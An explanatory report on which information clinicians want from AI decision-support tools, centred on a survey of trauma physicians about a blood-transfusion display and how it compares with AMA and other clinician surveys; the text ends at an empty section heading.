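# What information clinicians want from AI decision-support systems

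## The kinds of information a clinical AI tool can give

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's care. Such programs date from the 1970s, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). Today they commonly run inside the electronic health record, where hospital staff write notes and order tests and drugs. Many provide simple alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test. Others estimate how likely a patient is to get worse or recommend a treatment, and developers increasingly build these with artificial intelligence.

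Besides its advice, a tool of the second sort can show how certain the advice is, which patient data went into it, and how often the tool was right when its developers tested it. Screens are small and clinicians are busy, so somebody has to choose what to show. The obvious way to choose is to ask clinicians what they want, but their answers are hard to interpret unless the question specifies which information it means and when they would see it.

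### Written rules and learned models

The older kind of tool uses written rules. Programmers turn medical knowledge from the literature or local practice into IF-THEN statements, and the software checks each patient's data against them. Sutton and colleagues call these systems knowledge-based.

Blood transfusion is a simple example. The AABB, the American association of blood banks, recommends that doctors give red blood cells to adult hospital patients only when hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is below 7 grams per deciliter, with a few exceptions. *Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* describes an alert that appears when a clinician orders red cells for a patient whose hemoglobin is above that threshold. The clinician can override the alert by picking a justification from a list. Another hospital's alert linked to the relevant literature,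 according to *General improvements versus interruptive or non-interruptive alerts in the blood order set*.

A clinician who doubts an alert like this can look up the hemoglobin result, read the guideline, and decide whether this patient is one of the exceptions. The rule may still be a poor one, but clinicians have the medical knowledge to debate it.

Written scores allow the same kind of checking. Komori, Iriyama and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of blood consumption score for pediatrics predicts transfusion requirements*, proposed one for injured children. A child gets one point for each of these findings:

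- systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 90 or less
- a heart rate of 120 or more
- anything short of full marks on the Glasgow coma scale, a standard measure of consciousness
- an ultrasound scan that suggests internal bleeding

Suppose a car has hit a nine-year-old girl. Her systolic pressure is 96, her heart rate is 132, she is fully alert, and her scan is positive. She scores two points. In the Japanese registry that Komori and colleagues used, about 20% of children with two points (181 of 912) received blood within 24 hours. A physician can add up this score mentally and can also question it, since a frightened child's heart may race without blood loss.

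Developers build the newer kind of tool from the records of thousands of past patients instead of writing a rule themselves. The records include what staff knew on arrival and what happened afterwards, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For the same girl, such a model might return 64%. The figure might be that high because her blood pressure was higher in the ambulance and the model picked up a fall that the score ignores, or because the hospitals that supplied the records transfused more readily than most. The physician has no guideline to check for the reason. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that clinicians who cannot judge the quality of an output may ignore correct advice or follow incorrect advice, an error known as over-reliance.

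The division is not strict, since Komori and colleagues also used past patients' records, and some statistical models are small enough to print on a card. The more important difference is whether clinicians can trace the advice back to something they can judge for themselves. US law makes nearly the same distinction. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that certain software falls outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations. One of the agency's examples is a tool for end-stage kidney disease that names the practice guideline it implements, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and flags any missing data. A learned model usually has no such guideline behind it, so clinicians need other information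 to judge its advice.

### Six kinds of information on one screen

Mastrianni and colleagues listed six kinds of this other information for a survey of trauma physicians. They took five from earlier research and added the probability at the suggestion of clinicians they worked with. The table shows all six on a display for the injured girl. The tool and all its figures are invented.

| Kind of information | Question it answers | What the screen shows | Level |
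|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended intervention | What should I do? | Start a blood transfusion | Case |
| Probability of the intervention | How likely is it? | 64% chance of receiving blood within 24 hours | Case |
| Patient inputs | What did it look at? | Age 9; hit by car; systolic pressure 96, down from 112 in the ambulance; heart rate 132; fully alert; ultrasound positive; hemoglobin missing | Case |
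| Comparison with past patients | What happened to patients like this one? | Of the 100 most similar children on record, 61 received blood | Case |
| Model development | Was it built on patients like mine? | Training records: 6,200 injured children aged 2 to 15, from four city hospitals, 2014 to 2022. Test records: a fifth city hospital | Model |
| Model performance | How often is it wrong? | Test on 1,000 children, of whom 100 received blood: the tool advised transfusion for 120, and 72 of those 120 received it | Model |

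A **recommendation** is a statement that the clinician should or should not take a particular action for this patient. It adds a judgment to the probability, because somebody had to decide how high the probability must be before transfusion is worth its risks. Two hospitals using the same model could give opposite advice about this girl if one set that threshold at 50% and the other at 70%.

The **predicted probability** is the model's estimate of how likely a stated event is for this patient. The screen gives the chance that the girl will *receive* blood, which is different from the chance that she needs it. Mastrianni and colleagues note that doctors transfuse some patients unnecessarily and that other patients bleed to death before the blood arrives. A model that learns from hospital records therefore learns what doctors did, which is only a rough guide to what they should have done. Komori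 and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own score.

**Patient inputs** are the patient data the model used to produce its output. A good list also shows which data are missing. The girl's hemoglobin is missing, so a physician who has just seen the result on another screen has information the model lacked. The FDA recommends that software identify missing, corrupted or unexpected values for this reason.

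A list of inputs is easy to confuse with an information synthesis or an explanation. An *information synthesis* is a display that organizes and highlights patient data without recommending an action. It might show the falling blood pressure in red and leave the physician to draw the conclusion. An *explanation* shows why the model gave this output for this patient, such as how much each input contributed. The physician can see from the list of inputs that the model had the girl's heart rate, but would need an explanation to see that the heart rate raised the estimate by, say, fifteen percentage points.

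A **comparison with past patients** shows what happened to earlier patients who resemble this one, or what clinicians did for them. The result depends on how the software defines similarity. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built such a comparison for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Their model turns each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, history and treatments into a point in an abstract space, where similar patients lie close together. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 nearest points and can count how many of those patients died or received a certain drug. The risk score in their design is one of these counts, so a probability and a comparison with past patients may be the same number. A physician who takes the second as confirmation of the first would be counting the same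 evidence twice.

**Model development** covers how the developers trained and tested the model: whose records they used, from which hospitals and years, by what method, and whether they kept the test patients separate from the training patients. None of this information is about the girl, so the physician has to judge how closely she resembles the patients in the data. A doctor at a rural hospital, where injured children may arrive after a two-hour drive, could reasonably wonder how well data from four city hospitals applies there.

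**Model performance** is how well the outputs matched the facts in testing. In the invented test, the tool made at least two kinds of error. It advised transfusion for 48 children who never received blood, and it missed 28 of the 100 who did. Which error matters more to a physician depends on whether they worry more about needless transfusions or about children bleeding unnoticed. Developers sometimes gather facts like these, together with the model's purpose and limits, into a short standard document called a model label.

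The last column of the table sorts the six kinds of information by whether they change from patient to patient. If the girl were replaced by a boy who had fallen from a tree, the first four rows would change, because they hold *case-level information*, which concerns the patient at hand. The last two rows hold *model-level information*, which is the same for every patient. Mastrianni and colleagues note that researchers who work on explanations make a similar distinction between local explanations of one output and global explanations of the whole system.

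Some information is not purely about the model or purely about the case. If the developers report performance separately for toddlers, the figure is the same for every toddler but does not apply to the girl. Software can also turn a model-level fact into a case-level one. The invented model was trained on data from children aged 2 to 15, so if the next patient is ten months old, the screen could show a warning that the training data included no patients of that age.

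### Choosing a tool, training staff, treating a patient

Clinicians may need information about a tool at three stages. A hospital committee chooses the tool, which may take months, then staff learn to use it, and finally they use it with individual patients, sometimes in a great hurry.

Regulators already distinguish between these occasions to some extent. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the FDA issued in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts, suggests that people may need detailed information when they are deciding whether to buy or start using a device, and what part it should play in care. During care, it suggests much narrower information, such as an on-screen warning at a high-risk step or when an unusual input appears. Between these stages, Sutton and colleagues recommend training at launch, ideally in person and led by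 an experienced clinician, with further sessions as new staff arrive. Mastrianni and colleagues would use these sessions to explain how a system was developed and how accurate it is.

This arrangement is practical because model-level information does not vary between patients, so a physician can read it weeks before the girl's accident. Case-level information does not exist until she arrives, when the physician may have no time to read anything else. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions cannot qualify for the exemption from device regulation. The invented transfusion tool would therefore be a regulated device no matter how much its makers disclosed.

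A physician who wants model performance left off the bedside screen may still value it. They may want it at the training session, or they may assume that the hospital checked it before buying the tool. A survey that covers only the bedside cannot distinguish these attitudes from indifference. Reading the information once is also not always enough, because developers update models, new residents miss the training, and clinicians sometimes see patients the tool was not designed for, such as a ten-month-old.

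### Asking for information and using it

*Stated preference* is what clinicians say they want when surveyed or interviewed. *Observed use* is what they look at, open or act on, as recorded by experiments, eye tracking or software logs.

What clinicians say about a tool may well differ from how they use it. A physician can easily tick "model performance" on a questionnaire, but may never open the page of performance figures while a child is bleeding, because reading it takes time. Conversely, a surgeon may tell an interviewer that they would ignore a machine's recommendation, then hesitate when one contradicts them. Many respondents have also never worked with the tool and have to imagine it. Mastrianni and colleagues caution that subjective measures can mislead researchers who study explanations, and the problem probably isn't limited to explanations.

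Observed use also has weaknesses as evidence. If the logs show that nobody opened the performance page all year, clinicians may not have cared about the figures, or they may have read and remembered them from training. In the second case, the figures could have changed how much clinicians trusted the tool without the logs recording it. Eye tracking has a related limit, since it can show that a physician looked at "64%" but not that the number changed the physician's mind.

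To find out whether information changes decisions, researchers have to supply it in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare the decisions. They often do this in a *vignette experiment*, in which clinicians make decisions about written or filmed patient cases. If the researchers have also established the right answer for each case, they can check whether the information improved the decisions. Researchers can't learn this from surveys or usage logs, because a physician can ask for a recommendation, read it carefully, follow it, and still give a child an unnecessary blood transfusion.

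## A survey of trauma physicians: recommendations first, model details last

Children's National Hospital in Washington treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms, where a team tries to stabilize the child while working out what is wrong. An emergency medicine physician and a surgeon in the later years of training lead the team together. They may get a report from the ambulance crew before the child arrives. The team first checks airway, breathing, circulation and mental status, then examines the child from head to toe. The two leaders must make decisions about blood and surgery while findings are still coming in. Mastrianni and colleagues wanted to design an AI display for these rooms and started by asking the hospital's doctors what it should show.

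### The questionnaire and the doctors who answered it

The survey concerned one decision, whether to give blood to a patient with severe blood loss. Doctors first selected which of the six kinds of information they would consider when an AI tool advised them on this decision. They then ranked the kinds from most to least important.

Much of the list came from research in calmer settings. For three of the six kinds of information (comparison with past patients, model development and model performance), the researchers cite *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, by Jacobs, He and colleagues. That team worked with primary care clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Primary care appointments in the United States last about 20 minutes on average, and even these clinicians did not want to decide whether to trust a tool each time they used it. For the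 comparison with past patients, the researchers also cite *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which describes the design of a system for interpreting chest X-rays. The researchers had reason to survey trauma physicians because the same information might not be useful to them.

The researchers emailed 79 surgical and emergency medicine doctors at the hospital, including residents (still in specialist training), fellows (training further in a narrower field), and attending physicians (finished with training). Nineteen (24%) completed the survey: 16 emergency medicine attendings, two surgical attendings, and one emergency medicine fellow. They had between 2 and 33 years of experience, with an average of 14. No residents or surgical fellows replied, although surgical trainees help lead these resuscitations. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of experienced emergency physicians.

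| Kind of information | Doctors who selected it | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended intervention | 17 of 19 | 89% | 69% to 97% |
| Probability of the intervention | 15 of 19 | 79% | 57% to 91% |
| Patient inputs | 15 of 19 | 79% | 57% to 91% |
| Comparison with past patients | Not reported | – | – |
| Model development | 3 of 19 | 16% | 6% to 38% |
| Model performance | 3 of 19 | 16% | 6% to 38% |

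The paper does not report how many doctors chose comparison with past patients, and its appendix lists only each respondent's specialty, rank and experience. According to the paper, "most" doctors chose the top three kinds and "only a few" chose the bottom two, so the missing count is presumably between 3 and 15, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The same three kinds also ranked as the most important, but the paper does not give their order.

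Of the 19 doctors, 17 selected the recommendation and 15 selected the probability, so at least 13 must have selected both. At least nine must have selected all of the top three items. Most of these doctors wanted a recommendation together with some means of judging it, and no more than four could have wanted one without a probability. At least 13 selected neither model development nor model performance.

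The probability on the finished display was the patient's chance of receiving a treatment, though Drexel University's news article about the project, *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, loosely describes it as the treatment's "probability of success".

### What nineteen answers can establish

With only 19 respondents, a few different answers would change the percentages considerably. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much. If the doctors were a random sample from a larger group of similar doctors, the interval would be the range of percentages for that group that are reasonably compatible with the sample.

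The simplest textbook formula works badly here. For 17 of 19 it gives a range of 76% to 103%, and no group of doctors can be 103% in favor of anything. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, avoids this by pulling the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when the sample is smaller. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of respondents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For model performance, p is 3/19, or 0.158. The formula gives a midpoint of 21.5% and a margin of 16 percentage points on either side, so the interval runs from about 6% to 38%.

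The intervals at the top and bottom of the table do not overlap. The lowest plausible share for patient inputs is 57%, and the highest for model performance is 38%. Because the same doctors answered about both, their choices can also be compared more directly. Twelve more doctors selected patient inputs than selected model performance. Depending on how the answers overlapped, 12 to 15 doctors chose patient inputs but not model performance, and zero to three did the reverse. If doctors in general had no leaning either way, each of these doctors would be equally likely to have chosen either one. Even the least favorable split, 15 to 3, is uneven enough that chance alone would produce one at least as uneven only about once in 130 attempts.

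The same check, however, gives little support for the order within the top three. Recommendations beat probabilities by two doctors, so the doctors who answered differently about the two must have split 2 to 0, 3 to 1 or 4 to 2. Fair coins would produce a split at least that uneven half the time or more. Probability and patient inputs tied. "Recommendations first" accurately describes how these 19 people answered, but it is weak evidence about what trauma physicians in general would put first.

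This arithmetic accounts only for chance, and the doctors who replied were not a random sample. Sixty of the 79 did not answer. If 36 of those 60 would have selected model performance and 24 would have selected patient inputs, the two would have tied at 39 each across all 79 doctors. There is no reason to think the doctors who didn't reply felt this way. If anything, a survey about AI may attract doctors who are curious about AI, and they might be more interested than their colleagues in how a model works. Still, a moderate difference between those who replied and those who didn't could erase a gap that chance almost certainly did not produce. Aleksandra Sarcevic, who led the project with Mastrianni, acknowledged in Drexel University's account that the study as a whole "involved a small sample of health care providers".

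### Nine doctors and a set of mock-ups

The researchers next interviewed nine emergency physicians at the same hospital, eight attendings and one fellow, for 30 minutes each. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers do not know whether any of the nine had also answered it. The interviews therefore cannot count as an independent sample, but they help explain the survey answers.

Each doctor described how they currently judge whether a patient needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery, then spent five minutes sketching a display that would help. The researchers showed their own mock-ups only after that. Some mock-ups synthesized information, and others added a recommendation. The researchers revised the designs as the interviews went on.

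The doctors were open to AI in the resuscitation room. One called it "inevitable", and another thought it could combine many data points faster than a person. Six of the nine preferred mock-ups that highlighted both abnormal findings and changes over time, such as a falling blood pressure. They also wanted a short, clean display, so the team limited the injuries shown to those relevant to blood transfusion or brain surgery, and used color to mark changes in vital signs.

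Some of the doctors had trouble with a probability or risk level by itself. One said that on seeing "medium risk" they would wonder, "is it recommended, or is it not?" This fits the survey, in which most doctors who selected the probability must also have selected the recommendation. Given only a risk level, a doctor has to decide how much risk justifies treatment, and may prefer a definite answer with a bleeding child to treat. The physicians who helped Xie and colleagues design their X-ray system had similar trouble with numbers alone. One asked why the AI was only 90% sure and what accounted for the other 10%.

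However, the doctors did not want to be bound by the recommendation. One was content with AI advice as long as colleagues' clinical judgment still counted, since "machines can be wrong too". Another liked having the patient data next to the recommendation because it let them "peek under the hood of the model". This may be one reason patient inputs did so well in the survey. A doctor who sees that the tool relied on an outdated blood pressure has a concrete reason to overrule it, while knowing that the tool is right 80% of the time doesn't help them decide whether this particular recommendation is wrong.

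The doctors worried about the legal consequences of overruling the tool, particularly if the hospital stored its risk estimates or recommendations in the electronic health record. A lawyer could later point out that the tool had recommended a transfusion and the physician had not given one.

More recent interviews suggest that this fear extends well beyond one trauma center. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 US physicians to imagine using an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. These physicians already had to click through safety warnings before prescribing certain high-risk drugs, and they knew that the record of those clicks could matter in court. They did not know whether a record of opening an AI recommendation, or ticking a box to correct it, could matter in the same way. Some were unsure enough that they would avoid referring to the tool's output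 at all. The trauma doctors worried about a record of disagreement, but some of these physicians were wary of leaving any record that they had used the tool.

This makes the 89% figure harder to interpret. A physician may welcome a recommendation that appears on a screen and then disappears, but object to the same recommendation if the hospital keeps it permanently. The survey question, as the paper describes it, did not distinguish between these cases.

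### A question about one moment

The survey asked only what doctors would consider while deciding about a transfusion, but how much information they want depends on urgency. One physician in Xie and colleagues' study said they would pick out the important abnormalities when in a hurry and look at the rest later. The team therefore designed an "urgent" mode that showed only the most significant findings, though one person who tested the system still wanted to see everything. Needs can change even within a single emergency. Kun, Mokryn and Shaer (2026), who interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, describe emergency work as a series of stages, each with its own information needs.

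Mastrianni and colleagues also did not ask what doctors would need to know before their hospital adopted such a tool, so the low counts for model details are evidence only about what doctors want on the bedside screen. Drexel University reports that the team thinks medical leaders need more information and support before deciding whether to introduce these systems.

The hospital may also have influenced the answers. Researchers at Children's National had helped develop the prediction models the project drew on. If the respondents knew this, they had less reason to ask where the tool came from than a doctor whose hospital had bought one from an outside company. Children's National is also a level 1 trauma center, which provides the highest level of trauma care. A physician at a small rural hospital, with fewer specialists to consult, might want a recommendation more or trust it less, but the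 survey provides no evidence either way.

Some of the options were also broad. "Details about a model's performance" could mean a page of statistics or a single line stating that 72 of the last 120 children flagged by the tool received blood. A doctor who pictured the page of statistics could leave the box blank but still find the single line useful. The list also had no separate box for an information synthesis or an explanation, so the survey couldn't show whether doctors would prefer well-organized patient data to a recommendation. The researchers made that comparison in a later experiment with 35 providers.

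The paper doesn't give the date of the survey. Mastrianni's September 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Designing computerized support for identifying and treating patients with life-threatening injuries*, covers the same line of research, so the physicians may well have answered in 2024 or earlier. Other surveys, with different questions and different clinicians, have found strong demand for the model details that most of these physicians did not select.

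## Why other surveys find strong demand for model details

*Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) reports an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 practicing US physicians, conducted in November 2024. One question asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how useful 15 kinds of information would be for understanding an AI tool's capabilities. Counting ratings of 4 or 5 as useful, 79% found it useful to know how the tool's performance is monitored, 77% to have information and references explaining how the AI reached its decisions, 73% to have performance and validation figures, and 73% to see examples of expected output. The lowest-rated item, how the system was trained, was still useful to 65%. Among the trauma physicians, only 16% selected model performance and 16% selected model development.

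The AMA's 2023 survey gave nearly the same results (78% for monitoring and 72% for performance figures), so its sample was not unusual. Early in 2026, the AMA surveyed another 1,692 physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of those who answered the question, 88% said it was important for adoption that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor them over time.

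### What other groups ask for

Researchers have surveyed doctors about medical computing since the 1960s. Several early surveys found that doctors supported it, though one team warned in 1979 that they might still resist computers in clinical work. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) started from the premise that computer consultation systems, an early form of decision support, would progress only if researchers better understood what physicians needed and expected.

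By the 2020s, many decision-support systems were models learned from data, and researchers were asking who had to be able to explain them. Hantel, Walsh and colleagues surveyed 204 US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023 for *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). About 85% said oncologists must be able to explain a treatment-decision model before clinics use it, and 23% said patients must be able to explain it too.

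*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with the trauma doctors. It surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 81% rated clear recommendations highly.

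*Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed oncologists in Luxembourg in early 2026. Of the 25 who answered a question about barriers to AI, 17 selected a lack of validated tools from the list provided, more than selected any other barrier.

Not every group asks for model details. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 151 professionals who care for older people in six European countries and the United States, conducted as part of the I-CARE4OLD project. When asked an open question about which decision-support tools would help, respondents most often named prognostic tools, which give case-level information by estimating what will happen to a patient. Only 34 of the 151 had used predictions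 at work. The respondents may have thought of prognostic tools because they were about to try one out for the project.

The table compares the surveys that bear on model details or explanations.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma survey | 19 physicians | Information to consider when deciding on a transfusion | Ticked any number | 16% model performance, 16% model development |
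| AMA, 2024 | 1,183 physicians | Information for understanding a tool | Rated from 1 to 5 | 73% performance figures, 65% training |
| AMA, 2026 | 1,490 physicians on this question | Conditions for adopting a tool | Rated from 1 to 5 | 88% validation by a trusted body |
| Hantel and colleagues | 204 oncologists | Who must be able to explain a model before clinical use | Chose from a list | 85% oncologists |
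| Darla and colleagues | 57 acute-care clinicians | Importance of transparency | Rated importance | 100% important or very important |
| Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues | 25 oncologists | Barriers to using AI | Ticked any number | 68% lack of validated tools |

### Could it be the small sample?

Chance alone cannot account for a gap this large, even with only 19 doctors in the sample. In the AMA's survey, 73% of respondents found model performance useful, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. If the same share of trauma physicians would select it, a random sample of 19 would include three or fewer such physicians about once in three million tries.

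Self-selection could still have affected either result, since most of the trauma doctors did not reply and the AMA report gives no response rate. A larger sample would not necessarily correct for self-selection.

### Different information under similar names

Some of the disagreement disappears when we consider what kind of information people wanted. The trauma questionnaire did not offer an explanation of an individual output as an option. Oncologists who insist on explainable models, or Emory clinicians who rate transparency as important, may want the reasons behind a particular piece of advice, and not necessarily a history of the model's development. An emergency physician at Emory told Darla and colleagues that a black-box tool "needs to at least make logical sense". A list of the hospitals that supplied the training records would not help much in judging whether it does.

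The AMA's list has the opposite gap, since most of its 15 items describe a tool in general and none is a recommendation or a probability for a particular patient. The physicians therefore could not show a preference for case-level information, and their high ratings for model details do not contradict the trauma doctors' preference for recommendations. Similar items also ranked near the bottom in both surveys. The lowest-rated on the AMA's list were the source and type of input data (67%) and the system's training (65%). The results differ more clearly on performance, since information on monitoring came second on the AMA's list and validation figures ranked in the middle.

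The physicians may also have had different software in mind. The AMA asked about AI tools in general, and its survey covered 15 uses, including translation, billing codes and draft replies to patients. Documentation was the most common use in 2024. A doctor picturing software that writes up patient visits may well want to know how anyone checks its accuracy, but has no transfusion advice to weigh against that information.

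### Rating, ticking and choosing

A rating scale lets physicians call every item useful. They can give all 15 items a 4, and the AMA's results suggest that many came close to doing so. The highest and lowest items are only 15 percentage points apart, compared with 73 points in the trauma survey. This is only a hint, because the range would also be narrow if physicians valued all the items about equally.

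A second question in the same AMA survey, about what would make physicians adopt AI, provides better evidence. Only 58% gave a high rating to understanding a model's inputs and outputs, which the AMA described as having a "white box" or explainable model, while 77% said in answer to the other question that explanatory information was useful. The same sample answered both questions, so the 19-point difference cannot come from specialty, sample size or the date. It may come partly from what the questions asked about, because a doctor can appreciate a list of references and still be willing to adopt a tool they don't understand.

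A limit on the number of choices changes the percentages even more. In 2026 the AMA asked physicians what would be most helpful for evaluating or implementing AI tools and let them pick two answers. Clinical evidence came first, with only 33%. With two picks each and at least eight options, the percentages had to be low on average, so this result doesn't mean that most of the 88% who wanted validation were insincere.

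The trauma doctors had no such limit, so a limit cannot explain their answers. Tick-box questions don't always produce low counts either, since 68% of the Luxembourg oncologists ticked the lack of validated tools. A yes-or-no box could still have lowered the trauma figures somewhat, because a doctor who would rate performance data 4 out of 5 might not bother to tick it. None of these studies gave the same clinicians the same items in both formats, so the size of the effect is unknown.

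### Choosing a tool or treating a patient

The difference in timing is a better-supported explanation. Physicians in the AMA survey were judging what would help them understand a tool, while the trauma doctors were thinking about a transfusion decision.

Some clinicians distinguish between what they want to see during care and what they want to read later. A nurse at Emory told Darla and colleagues that they would like a short version of an alert and then to "click to see the studies when I actually have time". In interviews for *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, suggested making explanations available both during and after a procedure, and one thought they could be useful in debriefing.

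When a survey question is clearly about adoption, clinicians ask for evidence about the model as a whole. *AI in breast screening mammography* surveyed UK specialists who read screening mammograms. They wanted guidance from a national assessment body, studies using nationally representative data, and independent prospective studies. A screening service needs this evidence before it decides whether to use the software, but nobody would consult it for each new mammogram.

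These comparisons all mix timing with other differences, such as profession, country and the wording of the question. None of the studies asked the same clinicians what they want to know when their hospital is choosing a tool and what they want to know when using it with a patient. A cleaner test would randomly assign doctors at one hospital to questionnaires that differ only in which of these two situations they describe.

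### Time pressure and specialty

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, some clinicians said they wanted less information because emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. One said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". Most of those interviewed had no strong wish to understand the algorithm's reasoning anyway, provided that its accuracy was high. Somebody therefore has to check the accuracy, even if the clinician never sees the figures.

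The Emory results suggest that clinicians working in acute care still want details. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock-ups of an alert that suggested switching an infected patient from one intravenous fluid to another. Seven preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the study behind it, and two wanted a brief message with a link. However, they viewed the mock-ups on a video call, and choosing a fluid usually allows more time for reading than treating a child's severe bleeding.

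Urgent cases can also give clinicians more reason to want an explanation. In the Emory survey, 75% of respondents would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust it for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The 14 clinical experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of Australian critical care, found explanations particularly valuable in complex or unfamiliar situations. In an emergency, doctors may therefore be less willing to accept AI advice without examining it, while also having less time to do so.

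Time pressure also doesn't explain why recommendations are popular. *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025) asked 99 primary care clinicians to imagine that their health system was buying a cancer-screening tool. The options had comparable accuracy but different outputs, and each clinician could choose only one.

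For colorectal cancer, 52% of clinicians chose the tool that recommended when to do the next screening test, and 16% chose the one that gave a five-year probability of cancer. More clinicians also chose the recommended interval for breast cancer (39% to 16%) and lung cancer (37% to 13%). The scenario involved no time pressure, but the researchers held accuracy equal, so the answers don't show whether these clinicians would have given up a recommendation to learn more about performance.

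The effect of specialty is difficult to separate from that of other factors. All the Emory respondents, including the 13 who worked in emergency departments, rated transparency as important. That counts against the idea that emergency clinicians as a group don't care about it, but 13 respondents are too few to reveal moderate differences between departments. The AMA surveyed 464 primary care physicians and 719 specialists in 2024, but its report doesn't break down the ratings of useful information by specialty.

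Clinicians may also differ in whether they can use the details. Only 28% of the oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. The odds of being confident were 2.7 times as high for those at academic hospitals and clinics as for the rest. Doctors who cannot judge a dataset have less reason to want a description of it on their screen, though they may still want someone else to judge it.

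### What clinicians give up when they have to choose

In a discrete choice experiment, people can't simply call everything useful. They choose repeatedly between hypothetical products, each better in some ways and worse in others. Researchers infer from these choices how much each feature matters to participants.

*Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility* (Hendrix, 2020) surveyed 91 US primary care clinicians about AI for breast cancer screening. Each clinician made 15 choices, and each time could pick one of two AI systems or have a radiologist read the mammograms without AI. The systems varied in six features, including the share of cancers they missed and whether clinicians could understand their reasoning.

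The analysis assumes that every product has a certain value to the clinician, called its utility:

U = β₁ + β₂ + … + β₆ + ε

Each β is the contribution of one feature at the level shown, and ε covers everything the model leaves out. The software estimates the contributions that best fit the clinicians' choices. A feature's relative importance is then

(β at its best level − β at its worst level) / (the sum of these differences for all six features)

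For understandable reasoning, β was 0.79 at the best level and −0.77 at the worst, a difference of 1.56. The differences for all six features add up to 9.48, so this feature has 16% of the total weight. The same formula gives the following results for Hendrix's other estimates.

| Feature | From worst to best level | Difference in utility | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Misses 15% of cancers → misses 6% | 2.68 | 28% |
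| Specificity | False alarm for 15% of women without cancer → 6% | 1.68 | 18% |
| Understandable reasoning | Nobody can understand it → clinicians can | 1.56 | 16% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data → randomized trial | 1.24 | 13% |
| Radiologist's role | Reviews no images → reviews all | 1.16 | 12% |
| Training data | Represents 50% of patients well → 100% | 1.16 | 12% |

Sensitivity mattered most, but the clinicians also cared about how the model was developed. Cutting missed cancers from 11% to 6% added 1.22 to a system's utility, and going from training data that represented half of patients well to data that represented all of them well added 1.16. Hendrix also found a group, about 31% of respondents, that gave all six features similar weight, with training data counting slightly more than sensitivity.

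So clinicians still want model details when they have to give something up to get them. However, in the experiment they were choosing a product, not deciding what it should display during an appointment.

The weights also depend on the levels that the researcher picks. Training data that represents only half of patients is a serious defect, and the feature would probably have mattered less if the worst system had represented 90% of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, describe this problem in an experiment with members of the public. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, but the wait for a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, which can make waiting time look unimportant.

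The review covers 27 studies that used choice experiments, seven of them with health professionals. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the studies examined. The format of the tool's results was the least important in nine. In one of the studies, *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), radiologists chose between tools for detecting breast cancer and between tools for predicting its risk. Effectiveness was the most important feature and presentation the least important in both cases.

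Other clinicians had different priorities. Physicians in Germany cared most about response time, and clinicians in Ghana ranked effectiveness last when judging a mobile app. Features related to usability came first in four of the seven decision-support uses in the review. People often value performance most in a tool, but Zhang and colleagues caution against treating that preference as universal.

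The review includes one experiment with trauma surgeons, but it can't be used to check the trauma survey. According to *Developing mHealth to the Context and Valuation of Injured Patients and Professionals*, these surgeons were choosing features for an app that injured patients would use, so their answers don't show what a doctor wants to see during a resuscitation. The review also doesn't describe any experiment in which clinicians had to give up a recommendation to see performance figures on the same screen. All the choices in it were hypothetical, and none of the studies compared them with what the participants later did with a real tool.

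## Recommended interventions

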